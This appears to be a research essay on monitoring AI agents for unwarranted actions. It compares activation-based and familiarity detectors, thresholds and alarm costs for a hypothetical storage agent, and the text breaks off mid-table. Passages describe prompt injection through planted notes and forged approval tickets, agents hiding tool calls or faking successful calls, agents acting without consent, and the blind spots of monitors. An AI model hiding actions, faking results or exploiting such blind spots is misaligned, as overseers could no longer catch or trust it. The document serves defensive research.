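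The simpler methods Advani tried averaged the vectors of all steps in a run. Two detectors using these averages, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, had F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.55, below the roughly 0.63 that flagging every run would have scored. In a 20-step run, one wrong step contributes only a twentieth of the average, so its effect easily disappears. A support monitor should therefore score each action separately and keep the worst score, as calibration on whole jobs already requires. Even Trajectory Guard did worse on long runs, with its F1 falling from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

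### A suspicious request and an unwarranted action

Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, reads the activations of a language model separate from the agent as that model processes the recorded run, including the tool descriptions. In the version based on Qwen3-4B, the simplest form of TACIT takes the activations from layer 22 of 36 at the last token, along with their average over all tokens. A linear classifier with 5,121 parameters turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means unsafe.

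The simple classifier learned from whole runs in six benchmarks. The full collection has 9,487 runs, 3,996 of them unsafe. A run is labeled unsafe if any step is unsafe, but the label doesn't identify the step. The classifier averaged a macro-F1 of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard model. Adjusting the guard model's threshold for each benchmark raised its score only to 65.5.

TACIT depends on having seen similar kinds of danger in training, and this is clearest on TraceSafe, a benchmark of unsafe tool calls. Its most elaborate version scored 86.5 when its training data included TraceSafe runs and 48.3, about the same as random guessing, when it did not.

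Jiao and Anderson also applied TACIT to the beginnings of two unsafe runs, adding one message or action at a time. This shows what a live monitor would have reported. In one run, a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without asking anyone.

| Latest event in the run | TACIT score |
|---|---|
| The patient asks for better settings | 0.81 |
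| The agent requests the patient's feedback | 0.82 |
| The feedback mentions headaches and muscle twitching | 0.63 |
| The agent changes the settings | 0.90 |
| The tool confirms the change | 0.92 |
| The agent reports the change to the patient | 0.88 |

The score was above the threshold before the agent had done anything. A monitor that stopped the agent there would have prevented the change, but it would also have stopped an agent that was about to refer the patient to a doctor. Jiao and Anderson point out that similar requests appear in runs that end in a refusal and count as safe. The labels may contribute to the problem because they apply to whole runs. If most runs that begin with such a request turn out badly, the classifier can learn to treat the request itself as a sign of danger.

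A suspicious request is different from an unwarranted action. Suppose an employee asks the storage agent to wipe last year's records and hide this from the finance department. The request is alarming, but the agent's action is warranted if it asks the administrator what to do. An agent can also take an unwarranted action after an innocent request, such as deleting the finance archive when asked to cut costs. A support monitor can tell these responses apart if its examples show agents referring such requests to the administrator, because asking would then have much stronger support than deleting.

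One could also isolate the action by measuring how much TACIT's score rises when the agent proposes it. In the implant run, the score rose by 0.01 when the agent requested feedback and by 0.27 when it changed the settings. But the score can also jump when the agent does what the user asked. In the other run, a user asked for a note about a budget, and the note contained a planted instruction to email the user's search history to an outsider. The score rose from 0.31 to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, before it had retrieved or sent the search history. As in Sinha's security test, signs of an attack may appear before there is any sign of how the agent will respond.

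Jiao and Anderson's analysis of the activations offers a better basis for separating harmful content from unsafe tool use. They estimated one direction for harmful content, such as instructions for arming a drone, and another for unsafe tool use. In the two general-purpose models they examined, the directions were nearly perpendicular through most layers. In three guard models, they removed what the two kinds of danger had in common and trained a separate classifier for each. Each classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of danger it was trained to detect and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Developers could therefore use one score to screen requests and another to check actions. TACIT combines both kinds of evidence in a single score. Training a separate alarm for actions would require labels for individual steps.

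### Hidden tool calls in unfamiliar conversations

Classifiers trained on known failures may miss new ones, which is the main argument for adding a measure of familiarity. So far, such measures have had limited success with language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors based on internal features worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all tasks and models. On *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in multi-agent systems, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.64 for the language model Gemma 4 31B.

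In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of whether familiarity helps. Their benchmark, MOOD, contains seven kinds of misbehaviour that they kept out of the training data. They trained a guard model on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then fitted a single Gaussian to its final-layer activations on the safe ones. To score a conversation, they added a multiple of its Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to the guard's own score. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alarm.

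For the 9-billion-parameter version, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, the largest gain from any single addition. Adding perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised the rate to 43.1%, and adding both raised it to 45.7%.

The guard mostly missed deceptive tool use, with or without the Mahalanobis distance. In one test set, assistants make tool calls and hide them from the user, for example to send private data to a third party. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the share of these conversations that the guard caught from 2.8% to 8.5%. In another set, the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed call succeeded, and the share rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%. Perplexity did not help in either case. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few words in such conversations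 are unusual, so averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Advani's averages hide a single wrong step in much the same way.

The Mahalanobis distance was also high for unfamiliar but harmless inputs. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone raised no false alarms, but the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the examples used to fit the Gaussian lowered that rate to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of the misbehaviour.

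## How the monitor behaves in situations that are new on purpose

In Feng and colleagues' test, safe Swahili conversations raised alarms because the language was new. People often put an agent in new situations deliberately. A user may give it a new kind of work, a tester may invent a scenario to see what it does, and an adversary may shape the agent's input to make it misbehave. The right response differs in each case, but the monitor's score may not show which case it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, separated unusual images from ordinary ones well, but that the scores for different kinds of unusual image, including adversarial examples, overlapped heavily.

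### New work from a user

Suppose the firm is closing its data centre in Oslo. An employee asks the storage agent to copy every volume to another site, check each copy and then delete the original. The agent has never closed a site before, but once it has copied a production volume and checked the copy, deleting the original is warranted.

In eight of the ten nearest examples, the agent refused to delete a production volume or asked the administrator first, so the score is 8. Only one of the 20 calibration scores in the first example is 8 or higher, which gives a corrected p-value of 2/21, or about 0.095. A monitor with a threshold of 0.10 would stop the deletion.

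Mahalanobis distance may raise an alarm much earlier. Suppose the developers reduce the decision states to 50 principal components. Ordinary Gaussian states then have an average squared distance of 50, and 5% of them score above 67.5. If the unusual request shifts every state in the job by 0.6 in a direction where ordinary states have a standard deviation of 0.05, it adds (0.6/0.05)² = 144 to the average. Listing the volumes and deleting one then both score about 194, so the alarm sounds at the first command and does not separate the risky steps from the harmless ones.

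Conformal prediction does not prevent these false alarms, because a site closure is not exchangeable with the jobs used for calibration. A few new examples can help, as they did with the Swahili conversations.

The administrator could approve the first 20 deletions in Oslo and add them to the reference set. Further deletions would then look well supported. But if the copy of the 21st volume fails and the agent's internal state barely reflects the failure, deleting that original would look well supported too. Grachev and colleagues' rule of using at most one neighbour from each job would prevent the approved deletions from having this effect, but the monitor would then keep raising alarms throughout the closure.

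### High stakes and few examples

Actions with serious consequences tend to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A monitor that flags actions with weak support will therefore often flag high-stakes ones, but perhaps only because they are rare.

This can make a useless score look excellent. Suppose 80 of an agent's 10,000 decisions are irreversible, and the only two unwarranted actions are among those 80. A score that is 1 for every irreversible action and 0 for everything else has an AUROC of 0.996. But among the 80 irreversible actions, where somebody has to decide which ones should go ahead, its AUROC is 0.5. Requiring the agent to ask before any irreversible action would catch the same two unwarranted actions without reading any activations.

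A rarity alarm could still help when nobody has recorded which actions are irreversible. Before the PocketOS incident, a developer might not have known that programs could not undo a deletion on Railway. An alarm on an unusual deletion would at least have prompted someone to check.

An action's rarity doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it could do. An agent that cleans up storage routinely deletes volumes, so its most dangerous action may also be the one with the most similar training examples. Renaming a volume may be rare enough to raise an alarm, even though the change is easy to undo. If the firm knows which actions are irreversible, it should use that information directly.

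The few high-stakes examples in a log may not come from real work. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups of tool calls were evaluations, and it could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered had taken place. The group with the highest average risk was attempts to add code for stealing API keys, disguised as ordinary features. If a company stored such calls as examples without checking them, the monitor would count them as support for doing the same thing in a customer's software.

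### Rehearsing rare cases

Developers could fill the gaps by simulating site closures, court-ordered erasures and failed copies, having an experienced administrator decide what the agent should do in each, and storing the states with the correct actions. The next site closure would then have relevant neighbours, and the monitor could distinguish deleting an original after a successful copy from deleting it after a failed one.

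Training on a wider range of cases can also improve the internal states. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a network on ten kinds of image and tested whether it could detect ten new kinds. They used the max logit, the highest of the scores the network gives the known classes before it converts them to probabilities. A low max logit means the image does not strongly resemble any known class. When they added 80 other kinds to the training data, the max logit's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. The Mahalanobis distance improved much less, reaching 0.59.

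Rehearsals help less with situations unlike the ones rehearsed. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines. They also gave it an "unseen" class, trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Rehearsing site closures may likewise help little when a firm starts storing data for other companies.

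Training an agent to be uncertain about unfamiliar cases can also make it worse at handling harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on a varied set of outside images. This improved the detection of most kinds of new object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in images that were noisy, blurred or from another collection. A storage agent trained this way might hesitate over volumes with Portuguese names that it would otherwise handle correctly. Adding rehearsals only to the monitor's reference set avoids this problem because it doesn't change the agent.

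The developers must also record what the agent should do in each rehearsal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a supposedly new case that was already among the examples. A detector for unusual documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, well below chance. The network had trained on memos and the detector's reference set contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

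Further tests on image networks isolated the effect of the reference set. In 20 cases, Balachandran left a class's examples in the reference set. In 18 of them, no detector without labels for the class had an AUROC above 0.65, although a classifier with labels could separate the class almost perfectly. This combination never occurred in the 20 matching cases where the reference set lacked those examples.

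If a monitor checks only whether a state is familiar, adding simulated disasters to its examples will make it treat real disasters as normal. A monitor that also compares actions can use the same simulations safely, provided each is stored with the correct response. For example, if the agent asked the administrator what to do in every example of a failed copy, those examples will give only weak support for deleting the original, even if the situation is familiar.

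A simulation also has to produce internal states similar to those in real work. The same difficulty arises when a tester invents a scenario to see how the agent and its monitor behave.

### A tester's invented emergency

Suppose a tester builds a copy of the storage system and writes an emergency scenario for the agent. A production disk is about to fill up, no administrator is available, and deleting the customers' orders would free enough space. The description is tidy and complete, whereas a real emergency would reach the agent as a series of error messages and half-finished tickets.

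The nearest examples might then be other tests. Deleting the orders will look well supported if the agent deleted freely in those tests because the data was worthless, and unsupported if it learned to refuse. Neither result shows what the neighbours would be in a real emergency. If the reference set contains no tests, the Mahalanobis distance may be high only because of how the tester wrote the scenario. A conformal threshold calibrated on real jobs would then stop both justified and unjustified actions.

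*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how strongly a prompt's format can affect measurements of a model's internal state. Other researchers had trained linear classifiers on such states to tell tests from real use, and took the classifiers' success as evidence that models recognize when they are being tested. But the tests were usually in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, while the real requests were conversational.

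Devbunova separated the format of prompts from their purpose in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One classifier was trained only on benchmark questions and real chat requests. Another was also trained on conversational test prompts and on real requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts each classifier labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Classifier trained on two kinds | Classifier trained on all four kinds |
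|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first classifier had learned to recognize the benchmark format. Rewriting the real requests in a formal academic style, without that format, barely changed its labels.

The second classifier did much better, so the internal states contained information beyond the format. But it may not have learned to recognize tests in general. Devbunova evaluated it on held-out prompts from the same four collections it had trained on, so it could have learned other differences between those collections. A neighbour search has no training to make it ignore format, so a support monitor could be more sensitive to format than this classifier.

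A tester can reduce this problem by starting from a recorded job and changing one fact. The copy succeeds in one version and fails in the other, while the tickets, log messages and volume names stay the same. If the monitor stops the deletion in both versions, it may be reacting to the scenario. If it allows the deletion in both, the changed fact may have had too little effect on the internal state.

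### New facts that barely change the internal state

Suppose the firm starts to store volumes for clients. Every volume in the agent's training examples belonged to the firm, so the agent never needed to consider who owned one. The agent now finds a client's volume that no server is using and is about to delete it. The state closely resembles the training states for the firm's own unused volumes. Nine of the ten nearest examples led to a deletion, and the Mahalanobis distance and conformal p-value are both unremarkable. None of the three methods raises an alarm, although the agent has no authority to delete the client's data.

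Li and colleagues' network had the same weakness. It was 95% accurate on the three classes it had learned, but its internal states for dogs and cats overlapped. A network can be good at a task without representing differences that never mattered in that task.

To find out whether a better detector could solve the problem, Li and colleagues tested four larger networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each set of new images, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from new ones using the networks' internal states. A real monitor could not do this, because it would need examples of the novelty in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the familiar images from the most similar new ones. In a further comparison of twelve networks, the largest network was trained on internet-scale data, and its classifier still fell more than 5 percentage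 points short of a perfect AUROC.

Li and colleagues call this error irreducible because no detector can separate inputs that have identical internal states. Their claim is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might pick up differences that a linear one misses. But those differences would be even harder to use with a monitor trained without the new images.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues computed principal components from familiar and new images together and kept the number of components that gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But which components helped depended on what was new. In one network, the 32 components that helped detect one set of new objects made the distance worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals. Developers who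 tune a monitor to notice clients' volumes may make it less sensitive to some other change.

Balachandran found a similar gap between the information in a network's responses and what a detector can use. In 19 tests on seven data sets, Balachandran measured how a network's output changed when random parts of the network were switched off. Classifiers trained with examples of the new cases could recognize them from these changes, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples always did worse. When the new cases were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the other detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60.

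Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a theory of why networks lose information about things that never varied in training. They treat training as minimizing

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the input, z is the internal state, y is the correct label and β sets the balance between the two terms. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The network gains from keeping information about the label but pays for everything else it keeps.

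Some features of the input determine the label, and others identify the domain, such as whether an image is an X-ray. If all the training images are X-rays and the two sets of features are independent, keeping information about the domain increases the first term without helping with the second. The best internal state therefore contains no information about the domain. In the storage example, ownership is a domain feature, because every volume in the training data had the same owner.

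Real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly, and an agent built on a language model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining. But fine-tuning can weaken some of that knowledge. Yang and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on datasets that each covered a single domain, such as medical or satellite images. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 38.9% of images from entirely different domains.

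*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) gives further evidence that a network's training determines which kinds of novelty it detects. The paper compared networks trained on fetal ultrasound images for four different tasks. The network trained to identify the scanner was much better at detecting images of unusual quality than the network trained for the main medical task, which developers would normally use.

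Making a network more accurate can make novelty harder to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently, using 21 detectors. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then got worse. Some techniques that help a network generalize also compress its internal states, so familiar and new images overlap more. An agent that handles new work well may therefore be harder to monitor this way.

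One remedy is to run a second check with a general-purpose model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. Yang and colleagues measured each input's distance to its 50th nearest example in such a model's internal states, and passed only inputs from a familiar domain to the ordinary detector. At the usual 95% threshold, the general-purpose model missed 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of those from new classes within the familiar domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports similar miss rates for a general-purpose model, at 1.1% and 81.2%.

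A general text model would easily flag a request for the storage agent to diagnose a rash as unfamiliar. An ordinary cleanup job that happens to include a client's volume is closer to a new class in a familiar domain, and the general-purpose models mostly failed to detect new classes of that kind.

Information that the final layers suppress may also be present in earlier layers. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training gives small weights to features that could help separate known classes from unknown ones. Its detector used the features both before and after the network applied these weights, and it detected unknown classes better than earlier methods. Developers could similarly test whether an earlier layer responds to a change of owner, though that layer may reflect less of the agent's decision.

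### What counts as familiar to the network

A defender of training support could accept these results and reply that the monitor only has to detect whether the network processes the current case like cases from its training, not recognize everything new in the world. If the network processes a dog exactly as it processes cats, its past behavior with cats is the best guide to what it will do with the dog.

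Dietterich and Guyer argue that the more successful detectors already work this way. Their familiarity hypothesis is that these detectors succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one network, images of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of new objects. On five sets of images, the max logit detected new classes with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, which is fairly good given that the new classes came from the same collections as the known ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.45 to 0.63, so a monitor may need a different measure from that one even if familiarity is all that matters.

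Familiarity is also a poor guide when familiar features are hidden or when something new appears beside them. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred known objects, the AUROC for separating them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Similarly, a storage agent doing a routine job might trigger a false alarm because a tool returned an incomplete list of volumes. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a detector to miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object still activates all the usual features. In the same way, a monitor could miss a single line naming a new owner among hundreds of lines from an ordinary cleanup job.

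*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble known ones tend to receive a known label with high confidence. The monitor may make the same mistake with a client's unused volume because that volume differs from the firm's own in only one respect.

The defender's reply therefore works for predicting the agent's behaviour but not for judging whether an action is warranted. If the network treats the client's volume like the firm's own, the monitor can confidently predict the deletion, but the deletion is still unwarranted because the volume belongs to the client. Local generalization can't justify applying the same action to the client's volume either, since the distance between the two states doesn't reflect who owns the volume.

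Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation to an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. A cat raised with vertical lines chased a rod held upright but ignored the same rod held horizontally. Knowing which lines the cat had grown up with would have helped predict its behaviour, but not determine whether a rod was there.

A monitor could look for new information separately. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats the parts of an image that known features don't explain as possible signs of novelty, and reports that this reduces misses. For the storage agent, a program could compare the current job's written record with those of its nearest neighbours and list any facts that appear only in the current record. It would then list a line naming an outside owner even if the internal state hardly changed. Most listed facts, such as a new volume name,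 would be harmless, so someone would have to decide which kinds matter.

### An adversary who makes the case look familiar

Suppose an outsider who wants the storage agent to delete the finance archive writes a support ticket that the agent will read, saying that the audit is over and the administrator has approved the deletion. If the ticket resembles genuine approvals, the deletion will look well supported, as it would with a false message from another agent. The Mahalanobis distance may also be normal, and the conformal threshold does not limit how many of the outsider's attempts the monitor misses.

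In Sinha's security test, planted instructions left clear traces in the agent's internal state, so a clumsier ticket might raise an alarm. But the classifier that found those traces had been trained on examples of the attacks.

Tests of DkNN on deliberately altered images show the difference between an adversary who ignores the monitor and one who takes it into account. Papernot and McDaniel first used three standard kinds of alteration designed to mislead only the network. Across handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the networks alone labelled between 0.7% and 27.1% of the altered images correctly, while DkNN labelled between 13.6% and 94.4% correctly and did better in every comparison. DkNN often recovered the right label because the neighbours in early layers still belonged to the original class.

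When DkNN mislabeled an input, the label's credibility was usually low. Papernot and McDaniel report values below 0.5 for most altered traffic signs. But credibility is a p-value, so about half of all ordinary decisions should also fall below 0.5. A monitor that stops actions only when credibility is below 0.05 could therefore miss many altered inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel then tested DkNN on images altered specifically to mislead it, assuming an adversary who knew the training data. The alterations misled DkNN on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They point out that the successful alterations often changed what a person would see. The examples they show are either ambiguous or look like the digit that DkNN chose, in which case its answer is arguably not a mistake.

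That defence is weaker for an agent. The forged ticket needs no hidden meaning, because it openly states that the archive can be deleted. An agent that deletes the archive has understood the ticket correctly, but the deletion is still unwarranted because the sender had no authority to approve it. A visible change also gives no protection if nobody reads the ticket before the agent acts.

Outside researchers later found that credibility was unreliable against inputs made with knowledge of the detector (*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, 2019). Developers should therefore not treat strong support as evidence that an input is genuine.

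An adversary could also exploit false alarms. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that deliberate changes could trigger them by making familiar inputs look new. The administrator could then develop approval fatigue and approve the deletion that the adversary wants.

Before deleting the archive, the storage agent can check for the approval in a system that only administrators can edit. This defends against the forged ticket without the agent having to judge how familiar the ticket looks.

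## Testing the monitor and deciding what an alarm should trigger

Before a firm relies on a support monitor, it needs to know how many unwarranted actions the monitor catches and how many warranted ones it stops. Most tests of the underlying detectors instead measure how well the scores separate familiar inputs from unusual ones. A detector can separate the two perfectly and still miss many of the network's mistakes.

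### Errors instead of unusual inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should test monitors on errors. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the model's output for it is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, the model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

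A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. An agent often has several warranted actions, so an input belongs in the set if the agent's action is one of them.

Errors are also easier to define than out-of-distribution inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the images became out-of-distribution, but each of the network's answers is either right or wrong.

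To test how much the choice of target matters, the researchers set up 54 scenarios with image classifiers. Each scenario mixed familiar images with unusual ones, which were new classes, adversarial examples, or brightened, blurred or pixelated images. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every familiar one. It should do best on new classes, where the network can't be right. Yet in most of those scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With the other kinds of unusual image, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

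The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were tested on catching errors or catching unusual images. Outside-the-Box, which flags any internal state that falls outside boxes drawn around the training states, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching unusual images. A firm that chose its monitor from an OOD leaderboard could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors.

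Guérin and colleagues gave the other five monitors the threshold that maximized F1, which developers can't know until they have seen the errors. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested more realistic ways to choose the threshold. They exposed each of 24 combinations of monitor, network and data set to nine threats, such as blur or a particular attack. They chose thresholds using labelled familiar images, either alone or together with examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

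Thresholds worked best when the tested threat was the only threat in the examples. Performance fell when the examples left it out, and adding the eight other threats did not help. Including all nine threats worked no better than leaving out the tested one, because its examples then had too little influence. Developers of a support monitor should therefore start with labelled ordinary decisions and add examples of a specific failure they expect, such as deleting the original after a failed copy. Adding a varied collection of other agents' failures could make the threshold worse.

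Dang and colleagues also found that maximizing F1 on unbalanced data produced a threshold that rejected everything in 116 of 864 experiments. They got better results by balancing the data or by maximizing the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. None of these methods accounts for how serious a miss or a false alarm is.

### A test procedure

Developers can test a support monitor in five steps:

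1. Hold out whole kinds of situation, such as all site closures, from both the reference set and the calibration set.
2. Have people label each test action as warranted or unwarranted without seeing its score.
3. Include enough actions from all four combinations of support and warrant.
4. Fix the threshold, then measure misses and false alarms separately.
5. Run simpler methods on the same actions.

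The first step is to keep near-copies of the test cases out of the reference set, because they would make the monitor look better than it is. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used different runways for training and testing, because images of the same runway are too similar. Splitting an agent's decisions at random could cause the same problem by putting step 13 of a job in the reference set and step 14 in the test set.

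On the new runways, the network made an error in 20% of images. Three monitors together caught 48% of those errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network handled correctly. The monitor that read the network's internal state caught 20% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correctly handled images. With light noise added to the images, a monitor that checked properties such as brightness caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all images, so reporting only its misses would be misleading.

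In the second step, the reviewers need the request, the permissions and whatever the agent had found out by the time it acted. They should not see how the job ended, because a deletion can be unwarranted even if it does no harm. They also should not see the score, because a low p-value might make them look harder for a fault.

The third step matters because nearly all actions in an ordinary log are both supported and warranted. Suppose the developers collect 100 actions of each combination, and the monitor flags these numbers:

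| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Unsupported | 79 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

This monitor measures support very well but is almost useless for measuring warrant, since it flags 82 warranted actions and 88 unwarranted ones. A test with only supported, warranted actions and unsupported, unwarranted ones would have shown 82% detection with 3% false alarms.

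Output confidence is an obvious baseline because it needs no stored examples. In *ReDAct* (2026), Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps of an agent doing simulated household tasks. The average uncertainty of the agent's action tokens predicted incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for its reasoning tokens. Many of the incorrect steps were only unproductive, such as visiting the same room repeatedly, so these results may differ for unwarranted actions.

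Developers should also test a text encoder, a word-frequency classifier and the rule of asking before every irreversible action. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one comparison in which only a word-frequency classifier would raise more correct alarms than false ones if 2% of runs were attacks.

### A test suite for a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* shows how developers can set up such tests. It runs a trained policy that lands a simulated spacecraft in runs of up to 500 steps, introduces one of nine faults at step 166, and records the scores of eight detectors. The detectors learn from 30 normal runs, and each fault has 20 test runs. Its Mahalanobis detector uses the recorded flight data, not the policy's activations.

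The table shows averages over the nine faults. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after a fault. Random scores would flag about 95% of normal steps. The delay is measured with a separate threshold set on normal runs, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
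|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over several steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state in normal runs | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement among several predictive models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the data from a compressed version | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
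| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal mean | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar runs move apart | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector with the highest AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs, so most faulty steps stayed below it even though they scored higher than normal steps. For a fault that exaggerated all the lander's movements, it had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps to react, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. If an agent is about to delete a volume, an alarm that comes even one step late can't prevent the deletion.

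The suite also controls for time. Some scores rise towards the end of any run, so a late rise can be mistaken for a sign of a fault. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 for distinguishing steps after the fault from steps before it, but 0.539 for distinguishing them from the same steps of normal runs. An agent's internal states also change as its record of the job grows, so developers should compare step 14 of a faulty job with step 14 of the same job without the fault.

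No detector had an AUROC above 0.636 on the hardest fault, which affected the lander's movement only when it fired its main engine. This is discouraging for a support monitor, which has to detect a wrong action in an otherwise normal state.

*OOD-RL-Bench* labels every step after a fault as abnormal, even if the policy still chooses the right action, so it measures how well a monitor detects unusual conditions. To test for unwarranted actions, developers could keep its design but replace the labels with ones that mark those actions. The published results also come from one policy in one simulated environment.

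### One correct alarm in 112

Test sets usually contain far more failures than real work does. If π is the share of actions that are unwarranted, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of warranted actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is unwarranted, and the monitor flags 90% of unwarranted actions and 1% of all others. In a million actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 unwarranted ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms would be correct, or about 1 in 112. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

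Detectors of hijacked agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, 1 alarm in 250 would be correct. The result also depends on which harmless runs the test includes. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alarms were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but 3.9% were correct when all the harmless runs were hard to tell from attacks.

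*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example of how a test can make alarms look more reliable than they would be in normal use. Its detector seemed to be right in 97% to 99% of alarms, but 87% of the test runs were failures, so flagging every run would have been right 87% of the time. The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms a team can handle. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the administrators can properly review 20 alarms a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.2% of actions.

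Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first may not save much work. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39% to 58% of the alarms from existing agent monitors were for safe runs, and correct and false alarms often had similar scores.

### When asking is worth the cost

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if mistakes are expensive and questions are cheap. The agent should ask when

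probability that the action is unwarranted × harm if it is > cost of asking.

Suppose an unwarranted action causes 50,000 dollars of harm on average and a question costs 20 dollars of an administrator's time. The agent should ask when the probability that an action is unwarranted exceeds 20/50,000, or 0.04%. Before the monitor checks an action, that probability is 0.01%, so asking isn't worthwhile. After an alarm, it is about 0.9%, and the expected harm of 446 dollars far exceeds the 20 dollars for a question. If there is no alarm, the probability is about 0.001%, so the agent should act without asking.

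The table shows the cost of different policies for a million actions. In the first three rows, the administrator always answers correctly. In the last, the administrator catches only 13.6% of unwarranted actions, the same share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test.

| Policy | Questions | Unwarranted actions that go ahead | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | $5.0 million |
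| Always ask | 1,000,000 | 0 | $20.0 million |
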